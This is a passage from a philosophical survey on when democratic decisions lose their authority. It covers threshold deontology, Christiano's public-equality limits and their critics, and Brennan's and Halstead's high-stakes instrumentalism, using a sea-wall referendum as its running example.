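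The threat of collapse should worry a democratic theorist less, since anyone who gives an equal say finite value already accepts weighing it against other things. But she may lose the idea that a vote preempts other reasons. If the losses from the missing wall count from the first dollar and the vote is only a weighty reason on the other side, the vote has not replaced the engineers' assessment of the wall, as an authoritative decision should. If the vote does exclude those losses, the view no longer looks like ordinary weighing, but she must explain why losses that counted for nothing at $4,999 all count at $5,001. Moore's dam works this way, and Moore credits the comparison to Joseph Raz, whose account of preemption the democratic theorist relies on.

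### One person short of the line

Alexander's best-known puzzles concern cases very close to the threshold. Suppose that torturing an innocent person is permissible only if it would save at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb. The police have his innocent mother and believe that he will talk if they torture her, but 99 lives are too few to permit it. They know roughly where the bomb is, so they trick a man in a wheelchair into moving near it from a place where the explosion might have injured him but would not have killed him. Now that 100 lives are at risk, the police torture the mother, the terrorist talks, and everyone near the bomb survives. The man in the wheelchair may be better off than if the police had left him alone. The threshold seems to have given the police a reason to endanger another person so that they could torture the mother.

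Cook replies that luring the man was wrong because the police used him as a means to an act of torture that was only barely justifiable. He accepts that once the man is in danger, the police may torture the mother.

Cook's own account of what the luring achieved offers a simpler way to resist the puzzle. If the police had left the man alone, 99 people would have died and he would probably have been injured. The plan of luring and torturing therefore saves 99 lives and prevents an injury, which falls short of the threshold. The police cannot improve their case by adding a danger and then counting its removal as a benefit. This reply does not cover every version, since a second officer who arrives after a colleague has lured the man finds 100 people at risk. But she did not create the danger, and it would be strange to ignore the man because someone else put him there.

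The same problem could easily arise in a democracy. Suppose that T is $5,000 per household and that rejecting the sea wall costs $4,900. The engineers could neglect an old flood barrier until the loss reached $5,100, and then claim that the vote no longer binds them. A defender of the threshold should measure the loss as it stood before the engineers neglected the barrier. She can also disregard residents who move onto the flood plain just to push the loss above T, since Alexander and Cook agree that people cannot justify torture by volunteering for danger. But if an earlier commission let the barrier decay, the present one faces a real loss of $5,100 and may act on it. Given these rules for measuring L, the extra-person puzzle does not seem a serious objection to threshold views of democracy.

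It is harder to say how to reason once the threshold has been crossed. In another of Alexander's cases, a terrorist hides 100 hostages in several places with a bomb at each. The police start torturing his mother, and he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now at risk, which is below the threshold, so it seems that the police have to stop, even though they have tortured her and saved only one person. Cook answers that the torture is one continuous act, justified as a whole by saving all 100. But he adds that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. The police would then have to wait until the end to learn whether they were right to begin. A defender would do better to judge them by what they could reasonably expect at the start. Alexander also imagines police who torture the terrorist's innocent brother and sister when the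 threshold allows them to torture only one. Have they wronged both siblings or only one, and if only one, which?

Officials who overrule a vote would face a version of this problem. Suppose that the missing wall costs each household $6,000 and T is still $5,000. A low wall would save each household $1,500, and a full wall would save the whole $6,000. If the vote's authority covers losses up to $5,000 and nothing beyond that, the engineers may remove only the excess, so they should build the low wall or something smaller. If overruling the voters at all deprives them of a say worth $5,000, the low wall is not worth building, but the full wall is. The schema "D binds unless L > T" is compatible with both answers. A complete threshold view must also specify how much authority the vote keeps once L has passed T.

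### Asking people where the line falls

Cook tries to answer Ellis by replacing the single threshold with a range and by changing the evidence for it. A person must keep the duty below the range, may keep or break it within the range, and must break it above the range. In Ellis's example, murder might be wrong up to Act 49, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and obligatory after that. Cook thinks this fits common moral opinion, because there are numbers at which most of us would blame neither the person who kills nor the one who refuses.

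He would find the ends of the range by presenting people with many hypothetical cases and recording where, on average, they start to be unsure that the duty holds and where they become sure that it does not. He calls this solution "democratic in nature". He agrees with Ellis that wrongs and harms have no common measure, but he regards threshold deontology as a theory of common-sense morality, so he thinks its numbers should come from common sense.

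Ellis had already rejected this kind of answer. He argued that a group's agreement cannot settle what is right, because people must be able to criticise their own group's morality. If everyone agreed on a threshold of 50 without being able to say why, he thought, their agreement would only be a mystery. Alexander also wanted a deeper explanation, even if almost everyone's intuition favoured 56. Cook replies that people can revise their intuitions through reflection and debate, and that a theory meant to organise common sense does not need to justify it.

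If a survey found that people who had never met kept giving answers between 40 and 70, that would be some evidence that they were responding to something and not choosing numbers arbitrarily. But Cook wants the average to determine the threshold as well as provide evidence for it. He doubts that one culture's thresholds can be closer to the truth than another's. On his view, if a society came to think that saving ten lives was enough to justify torture, it would be enough there. He also sets aside the answers of absolutists and strict consequentialists, because their intuitions conflict with common sense. This makes it easier to find an average, but these are the people the threshold deontologist is arguing with, and leaving them out does not answer them.

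### A line for overruling voters

Legislators often draw arbitrary lines, and few people object. Almost anyone would agree that three is too young to vote and thirty is too old to have to wait, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* suggests that reflection might narrow the choice to somewhere between 16 and 21. Legislators then pick a number. Ellis thinks this holds a lesson for morality. A law's aim shows roughly where the line should go, and because nothing else determines the exact point, lawmakers may stipulate it. He proposes treating moral requirements as an extension of the law, with the same aims.

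This proposal is more attractive for democratic authority than for torture. It is hard to believe that a legislature could make torture right by choosing a number. But the duty to respect a referendum already depends on institutions that people have set up, and a constitution could specify when a vote stops being binding. If it set the threshold at $5,000 per household, nobody could reasonably object just because $4,900 would have done as well.

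The voting age is an easy case, though, partly because little is lost if the line is slightly wrong. A seventeen-year-old who misses an election can vote in the next one. Under the schema, a country must bear the whole of a loss just below T, but its voters lose the decision altogether if the loss would be just above T. The article on moral status proposes a remedy for this kind of problem. It considers a theory with a threshold at level 5 of some capacity, which gives a being at level 4 a moral status of 4 and a being at level 6 a status of 10. The article argues that such a large jump is unreasonable because nobody can justify putting the line at exactly 5. It proposes that beings just either side of the line should have a similar status, and that large differences should depend mainly on how far they are from it. People who think that justice requires everyone to have enough money face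 a similar difficulty, because someone a dollar below the line is hardly worse off than someone a dollar above it. They too could say that a person's claim to help gets stronger the further they are below the line.

A threshold view of democracy could adopt the same remedy. If the loss is a little over T, officials might be allowed only to delay carrying out the decision and ask the voters to reconsider. If it is many times T, they might be allowed to build the wall at once. An error of $100 in setting T would then affect whether voters had to vote twice, but no longer who made the decision. The remedy makes the arbitrariness much easier to accept, though it does not remove it, since someone must still say when delay becomes permissible. Delay is also no help if the surge is due tomorrow.

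Finding the rough range within which officials could stipulate a line is harder, because Ellis's method requires an aim. If democracy binds people only because it tends to produce good results, the aim is clear enough, since the harm from a bad vote and the harm from weakening the practice of voting are both bad results. We can then argue about T the way we argue about speeding to a hospital. If democracy binds people because it treats them as equals, there is no obvious rate at which equal treatment converts into household income, and Ellis's objection applies fully. The objection has less force against a limit that equality itself sets, such as one that protects a minority's right to vote, because equality then supports both the vote's authority and the limit on it.

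Filling the gap with Cook's survey has democratic appeal because it asks people what they think, but those people are also the ones the threshold would overrule. Suppose their average answer is that a vote should stop binding when it costs each household $8,000. If most of them live inland, they have little reason to choose a figure that protects the coastal villages. A government could gain more freedom to ignore referendums by persuading the public that referendums matter less. Cook's decision to set aside people with extreme views is also harder to defend here, because a citizen who thinks that votes always bind, or that they never do, has the same claim to an equal say as everyone else.

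Voters may still be able to help set the line. People can be badly wrong about floods and still judge sensibly how far they want their mistakes to bind them, just as someone can decide before a party that her friends should take her car keys if she drinks too much. If citizens chose T in advance, without knowing which votes it would affect, officials who overruled a later vote would be enforcing one popular decision against another. This is probably the best use of common opinion, though it doesn't settle who may declare that a loss has passed T.

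But it makes the limit depend on the voters' consent, which they might withhold. Suppose they decide that no loss could cancel a referendum, then vote against the wall, and the surge is certain to drown a tenth of the population. Anyone who still holds a threshold view must say that the engineers may build the wall anyway. That means accepting a limit that the voters did not set, and finding a reason for it that does not come from a survey. Johnson's argument could provide one for a disaster on this scale, because the people who would drown have the same standing as those who voted. But it does not provide a figure, so the arbitrariness objection is strongest for losses well short of disaster, where the exact figure decides whether the vote binds.

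## Christiano on how democracy can lose its authority, 2004 to 2011

A limit that voters did not choose needs a justification, which might be found in whatever makes votes binding. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano developed this idea in an article, *The authority of democracy* (2004), and then in a book, *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). In the book, he argues that a democracy has no authority to violate democratic and liberal rights, and that its authority weakens if it creates persistent minorities or leaves some people without a basic economic minimum.

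In 2011, the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* published a symposium on the book, in which two of the critics questioned these limits from opposite directions. Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, argues that even a vote that violates someone's rights keeps some authority. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, suspects that authority depends on results after all. Christiano (2011) answers both in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*.

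### Why an equal say binds

Christiano starts from the claim that everyone's well-being matters equally, and concludes that justice requires institutions to advance everyone's interests equally. Mladenović (2015), in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*, traces the starting claim to Christiano's view of what a person is. On that view, people can appreciate and create things of value, this capacity gives each of them the same moral status, and a person's well-being consists in exercising it happily. This argument does not yet favour voting, because a sufficiently wise and kind dictator could, in principle, advance everyone's interests equally.

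The case for voting also depends on what Christiano calls public equality, the demand that people be able to see that their society treats them as equals. In an example of his that Mladenović retells, a debtor pays what he owes straight into his creditor's bank account without telling him. The creditor has had many transactions that day, so he misses the payment and telephones to ask for his money. Christiano thinks that the creditor, though paid in full, still lacks something he would have had if the debtor had handed him the money in person. The demand is fairly weak, because people need only be able in principle to see that they are treated as equals, even if they never notice it.

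According to a review of *The Constitution of Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christiano thinks this matters because people differ in their talents and surroundings, make mistakes, and tend to interpret other people's interests in ways that suit their own. Each person therefore has an interest in correcting for other people's biases, in being at home in her society, and in having others recognise her as an equal. If only inland residents could vote on sea defences, for example, they would probably underestimate what floods do to a fishing village, even with the best intentions. The villagers would have to live under arrangements that made sense mainly to other people, and everyone could see that the villagers' judgement had not counted.

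The argument for democratic authority then has four steps:

1. A society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see.
2. Its members disagree about which laws treat people as equals, so they cannot all see their equality in the content of the laws.
3. They can all see it in a procedure that gives everyone an equal say.
4. Treating people publicly as equals takes precedence over the other demands of equality, so members must comply with the result even when they think it unjust.

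Christiano's emphasis on what people can see suggests a reply to Viehoff, who objected that someone who defies an unjust law acts because the law is unjust and is not putting her own judgement above other people's. Her fellow citizens disagree with her about whether the law is unjust, but they can see that she has set aside a decision in which they all had an equal say.

The third step is open to doubt. Estlund (2009), in *Debate*, imagines a country that gives extra votes to people with a college education because it thinks they have better judgement. This need not convey that their interests matter more. Christiano answers that any choice of experts would be controversial, and that some citizens could reasonably doubt that the experts would honour their interests. Estlund replies that doubting whether experts will succeed is different from suspecting them of bias. This seems right about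 narrow technical questions. The residents of the coastal country could accept that the engineers know more about floods without feeling ranked below them. But deciding about the wall also requires judging how much tax one family should pay to protect another family's house, and the engineers' knowledge of floods does not explain why their view on that should prevail.

Christiano applies the argument most confidently to people who share what he calls a common world, in which everyone has roughly equal stakes in how the society develops. He guesses that this describes 80 to 90 percent of the population in many political societies. People in the lowest-lying villages have more at stake in the sea-wall referendum than people in the hills, but Christiano means their stakes in the whole system of laws, courts, schools and public services. If inland residents had almost nothing at stake in anything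 that happened on the coast, his case for giving them an equal vote would be much weaker.

### Undercutting and countervailing limits

An equal say is only part of what public equality requires. Christiano thinks that because people disagree about how to live, they can publicly treat one another as equals only if everyone has strong rights to privacy and to freedom of conscience, association and expression. They also need a minimum of economic resources. He deliberately keeps the list short because people must be able to recognise each item as equal treatment whatever their other disagreements, and a longer list would include items they dispute.

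The limit on democratic authority follows from its basis, which is that an assembly that gives everyone an equal say realises public equality. If the assembly knowingly passes a law that violates the core of someone's democratic or liberal rights, its decision no longer expresses the equality of all members, so the reason to obey it no longer applies. Suppose a majority votes to bar the residents of the lowest-lying villages from all future referendums. Everyone had a vote on the ban, but the value of an equal say cannot explain why the villagers must accept it.

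Christiano calls this an undercutting limit and contrasts it with a countervailing one. At a countervailing limit, the way a decision was made still gives people some reason to comply, but the reasons against complying are stronger. At an undercutting limit, the way it was made gives them no reason to comply, so even a weak reason against complying is enough. The ban on the villagers is an undercutting case. If a vote against the sea wall stops being binding because a storm surge is on the way, the limit is countervailing, since everyone had an equal say and the vote deprived nobody of a basic right.

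As Ten explains, only the law that violates public equality loses its authority. The villagers have no duty to accept the ban as a democratic decision, but they must still pay their taxes. They may also have practical reasons to comply with the ban for a while, for example if defying it would weaken the legal system as a whole.

An undercutting limit fits with the idea that a vote replaces each citizen's own assessment of the merits. A villager can find out whether the ban binds her by checking whether the law clearly takes away a basic right, which Christiano expects people to recognise even when they disagree about much else. Under a limit based on outcome loss, she would have to reopen the debate about flood policy, because the size of the loss is one of the things the voters disagreed about.

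Christiano would let courts enforce the limit on democratic authority by striking down laws that violate public equality, provided that they do so reliably and reliably leave other laws alone. He is not sure that American courts meet both conditions.

### Whether a wrongful vote keeps some weight

Brettschneider agrees that courts should sometimes strike down democratic laws to protect equality, but he denies that W ever falls to zero. He thinks citizens have a pro tanto duty to obey any law produced by a democratic procedure, meaning a duty that still counts when another duty outweighs it. He compares it to a promise. If you have promised to meet a friend for coffee and see an accident on the way, you should stop to help the victim, but you still owe your friend something, such as an apology or a later meeting. Similarly, he thinks people who break segregation laws should accept their punishment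 to show some fidelity to the particular law they have broken.

His other example is *Texas v. Johnson*, the 1989 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against burning the American flag. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought democracy loses nothing through decisions like this. Brettschneider thinks it does, because it would have been better if the Texas legislature had changed the law itself or had never passed it.

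A worry about the word "intrinsic" underlies these examples. If democratic procedure has value apart from its results, it is hard to see how a bad result could destroy that value. A theory that allows this seems to treat the procedure as a means to good results, which is the instrumentalism that both philosophers reject.

Christiano replies that something can be valuable in itself, apart from its results, but only in certain circumstances. He takes this distinction between intrinsic and unconditional value from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Many people think that pleasure is good in itself but that a sadist's pleasure in someone's pain is not good at all. Keeping a promise may normally be valuable in itself, but not if the promise was to do something seriously immoral. Christiano uses these examples, without insisting on either verdict, to show that the idea is coherent and that an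 equal say could be valuable for its own sake except when people use it to deny someone's equality.

This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it does not show that the value of democracy is conditional in this way. Christiano supports that claim with another case, in which a legislature forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. A court may surely overturn the law. But if every democratic decision carries weight just because people made it democratically, it is hard to see how one citizen's vote in one or two elections could outweigh it. The balancing view therefore seems to imply that some small but clear violations of equality have to stand.

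The sea wall case makes the difficulty worse. To protect the excluded citizen, a defender of balancing must make W smaller than the importance of one person's vote in one election. But if W is that small, a loss of $200 for every household would presumably outweigh it too, and officials could overrule almost any mistaken vote. Brettschneider's best reply is probably that a law singling out the citizen publicly marks her as less than an equal, and that this wrong may matter far more than the loss of one vote. He could also let W shrink as laws depart further from equality. But W would then have to be close to zero in cases like this, and his view would differ little in practice from Christiano's.

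The other examples are less decisive. Christiano agrees that something is lost when a court has to step in, because a just decision by the assembly would have had a value that a court's decision cannot have. Both philosophers would rather have free speech protected by a legislature than by a court, and by a court than not at all. They disagree only about whether the bad law had any value, which the flag case cannot settle. On civil disobedience, Christiano says that accepting punishment can show good faith and loyalty to the law in general, and that the segregation laws Martin Luther King opposed did not have particularly strong democratic credentials.

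The two kinds of promise suggest that each philosopher is right about a different kind of limit. There was nothing wrong with the promise to meet for coffee, but the accident made something else more important. A vote against the sea wall is like that promise. It is an acceptable use of an equal say, even if a storm surge could make it too dangerous to carry out, and officials who then overruled it would owe the voters an explanation. The ban on the villagers is more like a promise to do something immoral, which a person hardly owes an apology for breaking.

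### The economic minimum and persistent minorities

The limits discussed so far concern rights, but two parts of Christiano's theory also refer to how well people fare. One is the economic minimum. People need some resources to exercise their democratic and liberal rights, so an assembly that leaves some of them without enough has failed to secure public equality.

Ten points out that this limit differs from the others in scope. Citizens can disregard a single law, such as a ban on voting, while obeying the rest. But poverty usually cannot be traced to a single law, so Christiano says that failing to prevent it weakens the assembly's authority in general. He also says that people who lack the minimum need not treat the assembly as having "as extensive a right to rule" as others must. Ten finds it unclear whether the assembly loses authority only over the poor or over everyone, and thinks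 it should be everyone, since the assembly acts in the name of all citizens. Either way, the schema "D binds unless L > T" cannot represent this limit, because it does not allow authority to weaken by degrees.

The level of the economic minimum is less arbitrary than the thresholds that Ellis attacked, because the minimum is meant to let people use their rights, and this aim shows roughly where the line should go. But Brettschneider notes that people often reasonably disagree about which policies would secure the minimum and whether a country has achieved it. In such cases he would have courts defer to the legislature, even if it has in fact violated the right to the minimum, whereas he thinks Christiano's view would allow them to intervene. Christiano could probably accept some of this deference, since he says that violations must be clear before they undercut authority.

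The other part concerns persistent minorities, which Christiano defines as groups of significant size that never, or almost never, get their way in votes. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people live inland and 30 percent on the coast. If each group votes as a bloc on fifty laws, the coastal residents lose every time, even though each of them has one vote. If both groups are divided on most issues, coastal residents will often be on the winning side, because those who lose on one issue can find new allies on the next.

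In what Christiano calls the pure problem of persistent minorities, members of the majority vote conscientiously for what they think is just, but they see things so differently from the minority that the minority still loses. His clearest examples are indigenous peoples in some societies. Rawls was concerned with permanent minorities that had suffered injustice for years, whereas Christiano thinks the lack of influence itself violates public equality. People who always lose cannot correct for the majority's biases, do not feel at home in the society and do not find themselves affirmed as equals. Their interests in these things are the same ones that justified giving everyone a vote. If nothing else solves the problem, Christiano would give the group partial autonomy or strong rights to be consulted.

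Equal votes, liberal rights and an economic minimum are therefore not always enough for public equality. According to Ten, the book adds a minimum outcome standard, under which a group suffers injustice "when its interests are not being satisfied above some threshold". Meeting this standard is not enough either, because a dictatorship could satisfy everyone's interests to that level without giving anyone a say.

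### Whether results return

Ten argues that these additions undo the separation between the value of democratic procedure and the quality of its results. If an assembly must give people the means to use their rights, it is unclear why only money should count, since a person with very little education may also be unable to make much use of a vote. But if every failure to provide such means weakens an assembly's authority, a great many unjust policies will weaken it.

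Ten raises a similar problem for the minimum outcome standard. Other groups can fare as badly as persistent minorities, or worse. Migrants desperate to enter or stay in a country may suffer very unjust treatment, and an assembly that believes popular myths about crime may punish some offenders excessively. Ten asks why these injustices should not undercut authority too. Christiano could answer that only the persistent minority suffers from public inequality, but Ten finds this implausible in the pure case, where the minority's members vote and speak on the same terms as everyone else and keep losing only because of how people's interests happen to cluster.

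Christiano replies that formal equality is not enough if a group has no effective means of influencing the law. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, makes a similar criticism of the view that democracy simply means majority rule. Strict majority rule serves equality if equality is defined by a set of formal conditions, but defenders of the view overlook the power of numbers and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. This seems right, since a coastal resident who had been outvoted fifty times would take little comfort in hearing that her vote counted as much as anyone else's each time.

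Christiano keeps his position on Ten's other groups. Public mistreatment undercuts a democracy's authority, but "major injustices, if they are not public inequality, do not". Excessive prison sentences may be terribly unjust, but people disagree about what offenders deserve, and democratic authority exists to settle such disagreements. A law that treated convicts as less than human would undercut that authority. The position is harsh, but Christiano can hardly give it up. If every serious injustice cancelled a vote's authority, voting would settle very little, because the losing side often believes it has suffered a serious injustice.

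The reply is less successful in defending the minimum outcome standard. A generous majority could keep a minority's interests above the threshold for decades without once letting it win a vote. A group with plenty of influence could also fall below the threshold through bad luck or its own mistakes. If the complaint is a lack of influence, the theory needs a standard for influence, and Christiano says in his reply that every significant group must have "some minimum of input". The outcome standard might still be useful as evidence, since a group that fares very badly for many years has probably had little influence. But the assembly would then have lost its authority because of the group's lack of influence, not its poor results.

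Christiano concedes that the intrinsic value of democracy is not enough to show that a country ought to be democratic, because democracy might lead to a great deal of severe injustice. But he would abandon it only for institutions that did much better. In his view, only the most severe, widespread and unavoidable violations of basic rights would defeat an assembly's authority altogether.

### Lost prosperity without public inequality

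Suppose rejecting the sea wall costs every household $20,000 over thirty years. The loss is spread evenly, nobody falls below the economic minimum, and coastal residents win their share of other votes. On Christiano's account, the vote then keeps all its authority. Doubling the loss would make no difference as long as these conditions still held, because the vote's authority does not depend on L. It also matters that the voters made an honest mistake about floods and did not knowingly deny anyone's equality.

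Christiano thinks prosperity is relevant to justice. Cerovac (2015), in *How the Principle of Public Equality Introduces Substance in Democratic Proceduralism*, examines his comparison of equal societies with different levels of well-being. In one, two people each have a well-being of 2, and in another they each have 5. Christiano thinks egalitarians should prefer the second, because there is no point in sharing something equally unless it is better to have more of it. He would even choose a society in which one person has 3 and the other 7 over the one in which both have 2, though he would consider the unequal society unjust. A vote that leaves everyone poorer can therefore be a failure by his standards.

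Cerovac argues that results should therefore affect legitimacy. If two procedures give everyone an equal say, but one leads to a well-being of 5 for everyone and the other to 2, a society should use the first. This is a good argument about how to choose between fair procedures, and it gives the coastal country a reason to require, for example, that voters hear from the engineers before a referendum. But it does not show that a vote stops being binding because a different procedure would have led to a better result. The argument also works best when everyone agrees on which result is better. Everyone can see that 5 is more than 2, but the supporters and opponents of the wall disagree about whether building it would make them better off.

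Now suppose that a storm surge is certain to drown a tenth of the population. Public equality may explain why the vote loses its authority in some versions of this case. If inland voters knew which villages would drown and rejected the wall to save on tax, their decision would show fairly clearly that they thought the villagers' lives mattered less. Estlund notes that, on Christiano's view, a procedure can show unequal regard for some people if its unjust results are predictable. But this explanation fails if the surge could strike anywhere, or if the voters sincerely did not believe the forecast. They would have made a terrible mistake without treating anyone as an inferior. Anyone who thinks that the engineers may still build the wall has to say that the danger outweighs the vote, even though the basis of the vote's authority is intact.

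Threshold views based on outcome loss therefore need a countervailing limit. Christiano leaves room for one, since he recognises limits that come from principles other than those behind democracy, but his book concentrates on the limits that come from public equality. The two kinds can be combined:

D binds only if D does not clearly violate public equality and L ≤ T.

Christiano's argument supports the condition about public equality. It needs no figure for how much inequality is too much, because he thinks that excluding one citizen from one election is already too much. We can't use the argument to set T, because that requires knowing how much prosperity an equal say is worth, and he says much less about this.

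His treatment of rights does suggest one way to begin. As Ten explains, Christiano compares interests person by person, so many small gains to other people cannot justify taking away one person's freedom of conscience. If we extended this method to the sea wall, we would compare what one voter loses when officials overrule her with what one resident loses if they do not, rather than add up the losses of all the households. A resident who will drown has a much stronger complaint than a voter whom officials overrule once. A household that loses $200 a year probably does not, however many such households there are. T would then be very low for deaths and quite high for money. But we would still have to specify how large an individual loss must be to outweigh one overruled vote, and the method would be hard to apply to floods that expose everyone to a small risk of death.

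Greenaway's (2015) McGill University master's thesis, *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, applies threshold deontology to citizens whose interests consistently conflict with the majority's and who cannot expect to persuade it. Greenaway argues that everyone has a duty to comply with democratic law because democratic procedures give equal consideration to everyone's interests, but that the duty holds only while the results meet a minimum threshold of equality. Drawing on Moore, he says that the existence of an entrenched minority can override the duty.

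This is how a countervailing limit works, but Greenaway's explanation fits an undercutting limit better. He says that an entrenched minority is a sign that the procedure has failed to give equal consideration to everyone's interests, and that democratic procedures have intrinsic value only when they give it. If so, the minority's duty to comply no longer has a basis, and bad consequences have nothing to outweigh. The duty would return once the government had done enough to offset the entrenchment.

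Greenaway leaves largely unexamined where thresholds lie. This is a smaller gap if his limit is an undercutting one, because he then has to say when a procedure fails to consider people's interests, but not how much harm outweighs a valid vote. Someone who defends a threshold on lost prosperity does have to say how large a loss is enough, because voters who make everyone poorer by mistake may have considered everyone's interests equally, in which case their decision still has its basis for authority.

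## High stakes instrumentalism and its critics, 2011 to the present

Philosophers who accept that a large enough loss can override a vote usually expect this to happen only in emergencies. But if ordinary political decisions already carry such high stakes, a threshold might take much of politics out of voters' control.

### Brennan's right to a competent electorate

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the American philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) begins by imagining three juries that each convict a defendant and later admit how they decided. The first ignored the evidence, the second relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks that the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict and that the state may not enforce it, even if it happens to be correct. It makes no difference if the same jurors decided other cases well,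 since this defendant's freedom depends on this one.

Brennan's competence principle holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision that is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that comes from incompetent or unreasonable people. His main reason is that careless decisions expose people to undue risk. A doctor who let a witchdoctor choose a drug by reading patterns in alphabet soup would wrong his patient even if the drug worked. Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges and politicians, and finally to voters, because voters choose who wields state power.

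High stakes in Brennan's principle play a different role from outcome loss in the schema "D binds unless L > T". The principle depends on what a decision could do to people and how voters reach it, not on whether they choose well. If lives depend on the sea-wall referendum and most voters toss a coin, the result fails his test even if they approve the wall. If they study the evidence carefully and still reject the wall, the result passes, however many people drown. A threshold on L gives the opposite verdict in both cases. An advantage of Brennan's principle is that nobody has to estimate what the best feasible alternative would have produced. But somebody has to find out how millions of people reasoned in a secret ballot, and voters, unlike the jurors in his example, rarely admit how they decided.

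He proposes an exam, much like a driving test, to screen out badly misinformed voters. He grants for the sake of argument that the exam would be unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about what it should cover. But he says voting-age laws are unjust for the same reason, and nobody considers them a horrible injustice. He thinks universal suffrage is more like enforcing verdicts from juries that everyone knows to be incompetent, and concludes that restricting the vote is the lesser injustice.

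Both comparisons are doubtful. A court can throw out a bad verdict and hold a new trial with a different jury, but a country cannot replace its electorate. To screen its voters, it would need to examine millions of people and trust whoever writes the questions. Under voting-age laws, almost every seventeen-year-old will get the vote by waiting, but an adult might fail the exam all her life. Brennan replies that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. He accepts that members of historically oppressed groups might fail more often, but blames the earlier oppression, as he would if few of them had the medical degrees that surgeons need. However, a patient can get good treatment from a surgeon outside her own group. On Christiano's account, people need a vote partly to correct other people's biases about their interests, so the exam would take this protection away from some of the people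 who need it most.

*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* accepts that voters need more competence as the stakes rise, but defends universal suffrage because restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. People who have passed an economics exam, for example, can still choose a candidate out of racism. Brennan is open to this objection because he treats competence as a right that applies to every high-stakes decision, even though he claims only that an exam would be an improvement. Brennan also admits that nobody knows whether exams would lead to better policy, and that a governing party might use them to exclude its opponents. He suggests trying them first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

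### Halstead's formal argument

Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, needs no claim about how voters think, because his argument is about what democracies do. It starts from a principle that gives the paper its name. Suppose we could feasibly use a procedure from set S1 or one from set S2. High stakes instrumentalism holds that:

If every procedure in S1 would produce a high stakes error and no procedure in S2 would, we ought to use one from S2.

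A high stakes error is a severe injustice in the outcome itself, whatever procedure led to it. The principle applies to particular decisions, so one severe injustice does not mean a country should never vote again. The principle also does not always favour elites. If only a vote would prevent a dictatorship's atrocities, it requires a vote. When several procedures would avoid severe injustice, the principle is neutral between them, so someone who accepts it can still insist on the democratic one.

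Halstead claims that nearly all democratic theorists are committed to this principle. Pure instrumentalists obviously are, and most other theorists combine concern for results with respect for an equal say. Some let any injustice in the results override an equal say, while others, including Rawls, Joshua Cohen and Christiano, require the injustice to be severe. Rawls, for example, would not let a majority deny people a minimum that covers their basic needs. Halstead does not need to settle whether such limits are undercutting or countervailing, since people ought to use the other procedure either way.

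His main argument is then:

1. High stakes instrumentalism is true.
2. In every existing democracy, and for most areas of policy, there are procedures that would avoid high stakes errors, and all of them are undemocratic.
3. Therefore, every existing democracy ought to use undemocratic procedures in most areas of policy.

Halstead does not endorse this conclusion. He takes the first premise from other theorists and defends only half of the second. He argues that democracies frequently commit severe injustices in most areas of policy, and that mistaken popular opinion is a very plausible cause, so other democratic procedures would probably commit them too. He does not try to show that any undemocratic procedure would avoid them, and says he is unsure whether one would. Still, anyone who accepts the first premise but rejects Brennan's exam has to argue that the exam would not prevent severe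 injustice, because it is not enough to object that everyone deserves an equal say.

The principle in the first premise favours neither procedure when both produce severe injustice, even if one produces much less. If voters would unjustly imprison 100,000 people and a board of experts would unjustly imprison 20,000, the principle does not favour the board, though the board is obviously better in this respect. Halstead could revise the principle to favour procedures that produce much less severe injustice, but he would then have to say how much less is enough and show that the theorists he cites would accept the revision.

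His claim about agreement also depends on how we understand "severe". Christiano's limit, for example, covers public inequality but not other major injustices. A theorist can let courts protect freedom of conscience without agreeing that every equally grave injustice justifies taking a decision away from voters. The narrower the limit a theorist accepts, the harder it is to show that democracies exceed it in most areas of policy.

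### Six kinds of injustice

Halstead thinks that all reasonable moral theories condemn current policy on drugs, war and climate, and that at least the vast majority condemn it on factory farming, foreign aid and immigration. Some of these policies plainly cause severe harm, but showing that they are severe injustices often requires a further premise.

In Florida, selling ten grams of ecstasy carries a sentence of three to thirty years. Halstead cites an estimate that one in 10,000 exposures to ecstasy causes acute harm, compared with one in 350 for horse riding. American jails and prisons held 560,000 people for non-violent drug offences in 2010. On most views, long prison terms for selling a drug with a lower risk of acute harm than horse riding are a severe injustice. But acute harm does not include addiction, and the 560,000 prisoners presumably included people who had sold much more dangerous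 drugs. The example is also awkward for Halstead's claim about agreement, because on Christiano's view excessive sentences are the kind of injustice that leaves a law's authority intact.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan meet any test of severity. Halstead reports at least 170,000 civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and more than 6,800 deaths among American troops. He argues that a policy is probably a catastrophic mistake if it kills 55 times as many people as the terrorism it was supposed to stop. A defender of the wars would reply that their toll should be compared with that of the attacks that might have happened without them. It is also unclear how much voters are to blame. Both invasions were popular in the United States, but officials planned them and controlled much of the relevant information. One of Brennan's own examples of a disastrous decision is a war that starts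 because military leaders misrepresent intelligence, which giving experts more power would not obviously prevent.

On climate, Halstead relies on the principle, which even strong nationalists accept, that countries may not impose massive costs on outsiders or future generations. He cites a risk of more than 1 percent that warming will exceed 6°C, and notes that many democracies failed to make even the limited cuts that the Kyoto Protocol required. This is probably his strongest case, because it needs no controversial view about charity, borders or animals. But the remedy is limited, because a board of scientists that took over one country's climate policy could end that country's contribution to the harm but could not by itself prevent dangerous warming. Halstead also allows that special interests may have undue influence on climate policy, in which case part of the problem is too little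 democracy.

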